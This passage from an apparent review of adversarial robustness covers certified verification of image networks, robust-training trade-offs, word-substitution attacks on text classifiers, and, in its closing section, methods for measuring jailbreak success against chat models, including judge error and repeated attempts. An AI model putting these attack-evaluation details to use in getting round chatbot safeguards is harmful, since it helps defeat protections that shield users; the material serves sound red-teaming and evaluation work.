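α,β-CROWN, which won the main verification competition in each of the last two years, combines these ideas on a graphics processor. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool tunes its linear bounds by gradient ascent, includes the conditions from each split in the bounds, and adds further constraints to rule out impossible combinations. For small networks, it can also pass the problem to a general optimisation solver.

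### Building networks that are easier to certify

These methods fail on adversarially trained networks because too many of the neurons can fall on either side of the bend. Certified training therefore adds the IBP bound to the training loss, to train the network to produce narrow intervals. Although IBP bounds are looser than linear ones, they work better for training. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that tight bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

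Training on IBP alone costs a lot of accuracy, so recent methods mix it with adversarial training:

loss = (1 − α) · loss on attacked images + α · IBP loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, such a mixture raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 64.41% and clean accuracy from 67.49% to 78.82%. Melis and colleagues got their 65.08% by replacing the first term with a comparison between the network's output on an attacked image and an adversarially trained teacher's output on the clean one.

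A different family of networks builds the certificate into the design. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a classifier's score function has a known constant L under the ℓ2 norm, then

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

is a certified radius. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.9 between the scores, R is about 0.64, the same as in the smoothing example, but after one run of the network instead of 100,000. An ordinary network's constant is hard to find, and multiplying together the constants of its layers usually gives a uselessly large bound. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. Lipschitz networks therefore hold every layer's constant to at most 1, and their training rewards large gaps between scores.

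*LipNeXt* (2026) reports the largest such networks so far, with around a billion weights, which beat earlier certified results on ImageNet by 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and by 3% at 36/255. Transformers don't fit this approach well, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

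### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2026 verification competition included these image problems:

| Network | Weights | Task |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | ImageNet, from one changed pixel to all of them |
| Residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | CIFAR-100 |
| Residual network | 3.6 million | TinyImageNet, with 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 |

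The VGG16 figure is limited evidence because it comes from only 18 problems, the easiest of which let the attacker change a single pixel. When every pixel can change, a few million weights is a fairer estimate of the size of convolutional network that can be verified, and even those networks had special training. The transformers are more than a thousand times smaller than the ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for ImageNet, and they classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

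The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One network in the competition has 67 million weights but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small pieces.

Running time remains a problem on networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report tests on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

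| Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven-layer, wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network might be more robust. If all its undecided images are robust, its true figure is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the other network. Finding out takes a lot of computing time, since the wider network's 1,433 timeouts alone took almost 17 days. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four H100 processors in each machine for this kind of check.

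Writing a competitive verifier has become easier. Two people had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months.

### Certificates for text

For text, the usual threat model lets the attacker replace words with listed synonyms. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions of the sentence, too many to try. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so a verifier can draw a box around the embeddings of a word and its synonyms and pass that box through the network with IBP. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) traces this approach to two papers from 2019. It proposes instead to bound how strongly each input can affect the output, and to train the network to keep those bounds small. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also bound how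 fast that effect can change, and report certified accuracy up to 23.4% higher than earlier methods.

Smoothing works on text too, with random substitutions in place of Gaussian noise. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to ChatGPT-3.5, using 1,000 altered versions of each input. The radius here is a number of words, and certified accuracy at 3 is the share of inputs with a radius of at least three words. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but a thousand model calls per input would be too expensive for most chatbots. It also works only when answers can be counted as votes, such as a review's sentiment or the solution to a maths problem.

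A certificate for text covers only the changes it specifies. One set of problems in the verification competition concerns a filter that recognises when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question, used a separate language model to convert each one to 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then checks a classifier with about 4,000 weights over that box. A paraphrase nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, so it doesn't guarantee that the filter recognises the question however a user words it.

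### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The table compares the best certified accuracies reported in 2026 with the AutoAttack scores of the adversarially trained teachers in the study by Melis and colleagues. All perturbation budgets use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset and budget | Best certified | Clean, same network | Teacher under AutoAttack | Clean, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | 72.41% | 88.67% |
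| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% | 54.84% | 41.99% | 73.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.35% | 41.89% | 33.16% | 46.78% |

SortNet, an older Lipschitz design, achieved the 40.39%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz methods the unquestioned leaders at that budget. The best ReLU network reaches 35.84%.

The highest accuracy under attack at 8/255 is 73.71%, about 33 points above SortNet. The adversarially trained network that achieved it is far larger and had far more training images, and certified training hasn't yet gained as much from scale. The small seven-layer teacher, also adversarially trained, scores only 1.6 points more than SortNet under attack. SortNet trails the teacher mainly in clean accuracy, by nearly 19 points.

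### When a certificate is worth its cost

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) argues that certificates end the cycle of defences and stronger attacks. Results for networks trained to be certified support this. The best ReLU network at 8/255 has 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.84% certified accuracy, so a stronger attack could lower the first figure by at most 0.85 points. But a developer who needs 65% robust accuracy at 8/255 can't currently get it with a proof, and the certified network misclassifies almost half of clean images, which makes it useless for most purposes.

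Certificates make most sense for small models that have few inputs and whose mistakes are dangerous. The competition's oldest problems concern ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Proofs about them once took from seconds to days, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each proof. A proof about these networks can cover a whole range of flight situations, which is more useful than covering a tiny region around one test image. For image models, a certificate is worth considering when the budget is small, around 2/255, and a wrong answer would be much worse than losing a few points of clean accuracy.

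Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than it delivers, and that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes. Besides the limits of any norm budget, certificates issued in use have another problem. The model certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the radius is 0.64 and the attacker moved the image by 0.5, the original would have got the same answer. If the attacker moved it by 0.8, the certificate does not cover the original, and the defender cannot tell which happened.

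The proof software can also be wrong. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that three of the seven tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had claimed. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but processors round. The organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine but not on another. A developer who relies on a certificate close to the decision boundary should therefore check whether the verifier accounts for rounding, and run the model on the hardware that the proof assumed.

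## What robust training costs and gains on ordinary data

Most images that reach a deployed model come from ordinary users rather than attackers, so a robust model also has to do well on unaltered images. It usually misclassifies more of these than a standard model, meaning one trained without adversarial examples. But it may transfer better to new tasks or cope better with noise and blur, though several of these gains shrink under closer testing.

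### How much clean accuracy robust models lose

Papers on robust training usually report a new model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) provides that number for 186 models on RobustBench. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best standard model | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
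|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

(Several figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. One puts every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy.)

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best standard model overstates how much accuracy robust training loses, because the standard model may also be larger, newer or trained on more data. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its own year barely changes the gap, since the CIFAR records date from 2020 or earlier. Comparing with the median standard model instead cuts the ImageNet gap from 17.9 points to 9.5, but that median comes from a ranking that includes models with accuracies as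 low as 38.1%.

Matching architectures comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but 94 of the 184 matches are proxies, which use a related network because nobody has published a standard accuracy for the right one. One of these comparisons appears to use the wrong dataset. *VanillaBench* puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The WideResNet-28-10, a smaller relative, has a standard accuracy of 80.75% on CIFAR-100, and measured against that the gap would be 5.6 points. The 14.0-point average from exact matches is therefore more trustworthy than 17.5, although it covers only ten models.

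Averaging over seven years of models also obscures progress. The mean clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models rose from 84.6% for those published in 2020 to 93.2% for those from 2023. The ten most robust models still trail the best standard models in clean accuracy, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 points on ImageNet.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. The first input value equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d further values follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small, so any one of them alone is nearly useless for predicting y.

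Together they predict the label well. With d = 900 and η = 0.1, their average has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/√900, or about 0.033, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can move the mean from 0.1y to −0.1y, which cuts accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the first value keeps its 95% accuracy, because a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1.

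A cleverer combination doesn't help much. In 5 of every 100 clean examples the first value and the average disagree, and the average is right. After the attack they disagree in 95 of every 100, and the first value is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two situations. To get 99% of clean examples right, it must side with the average in at least four fifths of the disagreements, so it gets at most 19 of the 95 attacked ones right. In general, if the first value is right with probability p and the classifier's clean error is e,

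robust accuracy ≤ e · p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data can't change this, because the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes from the task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs of different classes are well separated, unlike the overlapping normal distributions in the toy task. They found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 apart under the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 brightness steps. Changing both images by up to 8/255 can close only 16 of those steps. The other three datasets they checked were also well separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. When classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member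 is both accurate and robust.

This proves that a good classifier exists for the collected images, but not that anyone can train one. Building the classifier in the proof requires knowing where all the members of each class lie, including those nobody has photographed. Distances between collected images also don't guarantee that an attacked image still looks like its label. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, an attacked image of a horse looked like a dog.

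Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show that a robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In their task, an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny extra feature reveals the label. A standard classifier is always right because it uses the tiny feature, but a robust classifier has to learn the rule. For a million training examples, their construction uses 26 large features, which have 67 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.5% of these, and the classifier can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%.

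CIFAR-10 resembles this task to some extent. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions along which its images vary most, and a standard network trained on the remaining 2% or so of the variance reached about 85% accuracy. Doubling the training data raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. Results from Yang and colleagues also suggest a shortage of data. One TRADES network classified 91.2% of attacked training images correctly but only 48.6% of attacked test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the test figure to 52.3% with no loss of clean accuracy. Much of the accuracy now lost to robust training therefore seems to be lost because of too little data and imperfect training, though nobody has shown that the loss could fall to zero.

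#### Mixing two models

A developer can also keep both a standard model and a robust one and average their output probabilities, for example with two thirds of the weight on the robust model. On a clean image, the standard model may give the right class a probability near 1 while the robust model gives a wrong class a probability 0.3 higher than the right one. In the average, the right class then leads by about 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.3, or 0.13, so the combined prediction is correct. Under attack, the standard model may give a wrong class a probability of 1. The combined prediction is then correct only if the robust model gives the right class a probability more than 0.5 higher than that wrong class.

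Robust networks are often only 60–70% confident when they are right, so simply averaging their outputs with a standard network's can misclassify many attacked images. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, transforms the outputs before mixing them and needs no further training. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness in *VanillaBench*, it comes closest to the best standard model, with accuracy on ordinary images 4.27 points lower. It has to run both networks on every image.

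### Transfer to new tasks

Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a task with little data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared robust and standard networks for this use on twelve image datasets. When they froze the network and trained only a new final layer, the best robust models had higher average accuracy than the standard models on all twelve. The robust models scored 81.2% on CIFAR-100 and 44.2% on aircraft types, compared with 60.1% and 38.5% for the standard models.

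The advantage mostly disappears when the developer retrains the whole network. Averaged over the twelve datasets, it falls from 5.2 points to about 0.75, and standard models are slightly ahead on two of them. Full retraining also makes both kinds of model more accurate, so the larger gain matters mainly to developers who lack the resources to retrain fully. The best ℓ2 training budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues link this to image resolution, since enlarging a tiny picture spreads each detail over many pixels.

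A robust ImageNet classifier can also transfer badly. When Malik and colleagues tested one as LLaVA's image encoder, it did much worse than CLIP even on clean images. The two encoders also differ in training data, so robust training may not be the cause.

Robustness may transfer between tasks, so one compute-intensive training run could serve many of them. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) proves a version of this for simplified transformers that learn a new task from clean examples in their input, without changing their weights. Standard pretraining can't achieve the same robustness in this setting, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The proof covers artificial data, so it justifies testing the idea on real models but not relying on it.

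### Noise, blur and weather

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are test sets of images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, found that whether adversarial training helps depends on the perturbation budget used in training. A standard ResNet-18 had an accuracy of about 74.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 95.1% to 93.3%. With the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 73.8%, slightly lower than the standard model's.

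This may explain some of the conflicting results. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially under fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published robust models without adjusting the budget. But their tuned models also got worse on fog and contrast, and the best gain on a 100-class version of ImageNet was from 47.5% to 48.4%.

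Training with random noise can work as well as adversarial training on corrupted images. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to half of the training images, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C reached 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for their best plain adversarial training. The test set includes noise, which favours noise training, but this method also doesn't require generating attacks during training.

Newer results support training with a mild attack. *Generalist++* (2025) compares several forms of adversarial training at the highest severity. On the CIFAR-100 version, a large network scored 42.1% with standard adversarial training and 47.6% with FAT, which trains on weaker adversarial examples.

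A developer who knows what kind of damage to expect can train for it directly. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), classifiers trained on simulated bad weather kept substantially higher accuracy than the alternatives as snow grew heavier. Training on the heaviest snow rather than light snow added another 2–3 points in the worst conditions.

### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial examples can also serve as extra training data to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues found that this helps when training data are scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added more real images, the benefit shrank, and eventually training on adversarial examples lowered accuracy.

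AdvProp, published in 2020, uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images to avoid that loss. These layers rescale each neuron's output using its average and spread over a batch of images, which differ between the two kinds of image. AdvProp's developers designed it to improve accuracy on both clean and damaged images. Kireev and colleagues got similar accuracy on damaged images from ordinary adversarial training with a small budget, so separate layers may not be needed for that purpose. But their method slightly lowered clean accuracy, so it doesn't replace AdvProp for a developer who cares most about clean accuracy.

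### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 16.6% for standard training and 10.8% for adversarial training with perturbations of size 1/255.

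Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, achieves nearly as much without adversarial training. It lowered the standard model's error to 11.3% and the adversarially trained model's to 6.7%, so the two methods work best together. Adversarial training helps less reliably on larger images. On the 100-class ImageNet set, ℓ∞ training raised the error from 10.0% to 12.4%, while ℓ2 training lowered it slightly, to 9.4%.

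A low calibration error also doesn't make a model useful. On a test with ten equally common classes, a model that always gives each class a 10% probability is perfectly calibrated. Large training budgets push networks' predictions towards such even probabilities, which is one reason calibration error on CIFAR-10-C tends to fall as the budget grows.

### New backgrounds and other natural shifts

Results on natural changes, such as new cameras, places or backgrounds, are the most disputed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models and distinguished two meanings of "more robust". Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy expected there from standard models with the same clean accuracy. Relative robustness is the model's accuracy on the shifted data minus that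 of the same model without robustness training.

On a set of video frames where a model is scored on the worst frame close to each chosen one, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points in effective robustness and −8.5 in relative robustness. If a standard network scored 65% on those frames, its robust version would score about 56.5%, although a standard network with equally low clean accuracy would score only about 50%. The robust network is steadier from frame to frame but still gives more wrong answers than the original standard network. Taori and colleagues found that most robustness methods gave no benefit on changes between datasets, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

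Adversarial training can make a network rely more on backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) explains why with a linear model. An attacker with budget ε can shift such a model's output by ε times a norm of its weights. Suppose the object and its background predict the label almost equally well. With a weight of 1 on the object alone, an ℓ2 attacker can shift the output by ε. With weights of 0.5 on each, the largest shift is ε√(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71ε, so using the background makes the model more robust. Under ℓ∞ the shift is ε either way, so using the background helps only if its features vary on a larger scale than the object's, which makes them harder for the attacker to reverse.

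Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets by pasting objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random backgrounds. It fell more than in standard models for nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but for only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. The most affected ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for a standard one. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places, the robust models' accuracy also fell further than their lower clean accuracy would explain.

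Later work has found exceptions. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce a model's reliance on a misleading feature when that feature is only moderately linked to the label. If the real feature is easy to learn, the benefit remains even when the link is very strong. They tested this only on artificial data. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit on real recordings. Whether robust training helps probably depends on what changes between training and use, so a developer should test both the robustly trained model and the ordinary one on data from the new setting.

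### Expected errors at different rates of attack

Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. A model's expected error is then

(1 − q) × (100% − clean accuracy) + q × (100% − robust accuracy).

The table applies this to CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and gives errors per 10,000 images. The robust model is the record network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. One standard model has the best clean accuracy in *VanillaBench*, 99.5%. The other is a WideResNet-28-10 with a published clean accuracy of 96.0%, used because nobody has published a figure for the record network's architecture with standard training. Both standard models misclassify every attacked image.

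| Share of inputs attacked | Best standard model | Standard WideResNet | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 400 | 632 |
| 1% | 150 | 496 | 652 |
| 5% | 548 | 880 | 732 |
| 10% | 1,045 | 1,360 | 832 |
| 20% | 2,040 | 2,320 | 1,031 |

The models break even when

q/(1 − q) = (clean accuracy lost) / (robust accuracy gained).

The robust model's clean accuracy is 5.82 points lower than the best standard model's, but its robust accuracy is 73.71 points higher, so it makes fewer errors once attackers alter more than 7.3% of inputs. Compared with the standard WideResNet, it makes fewer errors once they alter more than 3.1%. On ImageNet, the robust ViT-g/14 has 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy, while the best standard model has 91.0% clean accuracy, so the robust model makes fewer errors once attackers alter more than 9.1% of inputs.

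Few services face attacks on one input in fourteen, so a standard model is usually the better choice if all errors count equally. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times the harm of an ordinary mistake, a robust model becomes better than the best standard model once about 0.8% of inputs are attacked. At a hundred times the harm, that share falls to about 0.08%. A standard model is still the better choice for a photo-sorting app, but a robust one may be worth its extra errors in a filter that blocks illegal images.

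The calculation also assumes that an attacker gets one try with a randomly chosen image. An attacker who can try five unrelated images has about a 78% chance of fooling the robust model at least once, since 0.7371⁵ is about 0.22. If one success is enough to do the damage, the robust model mostly delays the attacker, and limiting repeated attempts may protect the service better. If the likely attack is a sticker or a cropped image, the developer should measure both models' accuracy under that attack and use those figures in the formula.

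## Testing the robustness of language models

PGD, the main attack on image models, doesn't work directly on words because it changes its input in small steps, and there is nothing in between "good" and "decent". Readers also notice every changed word, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*.

A single edit can also change the correct answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie". A sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, *should* then change its answer.

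*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) lists four constraints that can replace a norm: the edit keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar correct, changes few characters, and doesn't make a reader suspicious. Which ones matter depends on the attacker. For example, someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar. An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the right answer, as when "why" is changed to "wherefore" in the input to a model that distinguishes modern English from Shakespeare's.

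### Ranking word swaps with the gradient

Gradients are still useful for text, because a language model converts each word into an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. If g is the gradient at one word, e is that word's embedding and e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

estimated change in loss = gᵀ(e′ − e).

Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced this estimate mainly for swapping characters, and *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) includes a version for swapping words. Suppose a classifier correctly labels "a good film" as positive. Suppose also that each word's embedding has only two numbers, that the embedding of "good" is (0.8, 0.2), and that the gradient there is (−1, 0.5).

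| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Cosine similarity to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | (−0.7, 0.3) | +1.55 | −0.80 |
| decent | (0.5, 0.4) | +0.40 | 0.91 |
| solid | (0.7, 0.5) | +0.25 | 0.93 |
| terrific | (1.0, 0.1) | −0.25 | 0.99 |

The ranking puts "bad" first, but that swap changes the true label, so the result isn't an adversarial example. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a cosine similarity above 0.8, which here leaves "decent" as the best choice. In real embeddings, this threshold can fail to exclude words with opposite meanings, which often end up close together because they appear in similar sentences. Many attacks therefore use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart.

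A 20-word sentence and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow about 600,000 single-word swaps. An attacker can use the gradient to rank them all by their estimated effect on the loss after one forward and one backward pass, which saves a lot of computation. But the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, and a swap can change the word's embedding too much for that to be accurate, so the attacker still has to run the model on the most promising candidates.

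Ebrahimi and colleagues caused a news classifier that reads text character by character to make confident errors on more than 90% of articles by changing at most 10% of the characters. People's median accuracy on the altered articles fell by less than two percentage points. Fooling a sentiment classifier by swapping words was much harder, and under strict constraints on meaning, the team could make only 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the test sentences that the classifier got right.

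### Word-substitution attacks and what readers made of them

Later papers reported far higher success with attacks that change words. In 2018 Alzantot and colleagues reversed a sentiment classifier's answer on 97% of film reviews, using only the model's output scores and an evolutionary search, which combines and mutates altered reviews. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin and colleagues, 2019) presented TextFooler, which replaces the words that matter most to a prediction with near-synonyms. Changing about 6% of the words in film reviews cut the accuracy of BERT, a widely used transformer from Google, from 90.9% to 13.6%.

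Both teams asked people to label altered texts, and about 92% of their labels matched the original labels. The checks were small, with 20 volunteers in the first and two judges per task in the second.

Morris and colleagues asked readers whether the attacks' changes preserved the meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the evolutionary attack's 2.70. The team then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until readers agreed on average, and added a grammar checker. These stricter constraints cut TextFooler's success rate on five datasets from 85–95% to 5–15%. TextFooler had appeared more successful than the evolutionary attack because its constraints were looser. With the same constraints, the evolutionary search succeeded more often, though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

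Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated that 96–99% of successful attacks on BERT did not preserve the meaning of the text. They had people rate individual word swaps and counted an attack as valid only if every swap preserved the meaning. If swaps are treated as independent and a share p of them is valid, an attack with i swaps has about a pⁱ chance of being valid. For TextFooler, p was 0.24, which gives 6% for two swaps and 1.4% for three. Swaps are not in fact independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that treating them as such probably overestimates the share of valid attacks.

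*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger study, looked at labels instead and surveyed 378 people about texts from nine attacks. The table compares its results with those of Hauser and colleagues for the four attacks that both studies tested, on partly different datasets.

| Attack | Swaps that kept the meaning | Attacks with only valid swaps | Texts that readers gave the original label |
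|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% |
| Unaltered text | – | – | 88.8% |

Judging the attacks by whether they preserve the label, rather than the meaning, gives the same ranking but very different conclusions. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be plainly positive, and a test of a sentiment classifier only needs the label to stay the same. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes were real errors by the model, while readers of BAE's texts did little better than guess between two labels. Across all nine attacks, readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label, compared with 11% of unaltered ones. They also recognised 60% of the altered texts as computer-altered, which matters for attacks that have to convince a reader, such as phishing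 emails.

So a tester should have people label the altered texts without seeing the originals, and count an attack as successful only if they still give the original label. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) instead restricts the attacker to character edits, because word swaps so often change the meaning. *LBA* (2026) uses GPT-4o for this check, which saves time, but GPT-4o can also be wrong.

### Judging attacks on chat models

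A chatbot's answer has no correct label to compare it with, so testers start from a list of harmful requests that the model ought to refuse, called target behaviours, and try to get the model to comply. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. The attack success rate is usually the share of target behaviours for which an attack works, rather than the share of attempts. Early testers searched each answer for stock phrases of refusal or agreement to decide whether the model had complied, but today another language model, called the judge, usually decides.

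Jailbreak tests can give misleading results if some of the prompts on their lists are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, but this is weak evidence about their safety if many of the answers were harmless.

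Judges make two kinds of error. If a judge catches a share TPR of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, and the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers 50% of the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge might catch 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of harmless ones, for a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%, for a measured rate of 60%. The second system looks much less safe, but only the judge's errors differ. When a model is very safe, most flagged answers can be false alarms. With a true rate of 1%, the judge's error rates on the first system would give a measured rate of nearly 17%.

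*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judges' errors using 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four open models under five attacks. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless outputs, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Combining them didn't help much because they often made the same mistakes. People labelled only outputs that a fifth judge had flagged, so the set left out the plain refusals that judges classify easily, and the judges' accuracy over a whole test would be higher. But an attack's success rate is calculated from flagged outputs, so the finding still undermines published rates.

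The simplest correction is to multiply the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people agree are harmful. If the judge flags answers for 80 of 100 behaviours and half of those flags are correct, the corrected rate is 40%. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that makes many attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. Collecting several flagged answers for each behaviour also helps, because they are less likely to all be false alarms.

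### How repetition raises the success rate

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. Most persistent attackers may therefore break a model with a reported attack success rate of 2%.

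An average of 2% doesn't always lead to 87%, though. It depends on how the chance of success varies between behaviours:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every behaviour | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% for a fifth of behaviours, 0 for the rest | 2% | 13% | 20% |
| 100% for one behaviour in fifty, 0 for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A single-attempt average can't distinguish these three models. Testers need to repeat each request and report the rate for each behaviour separately.

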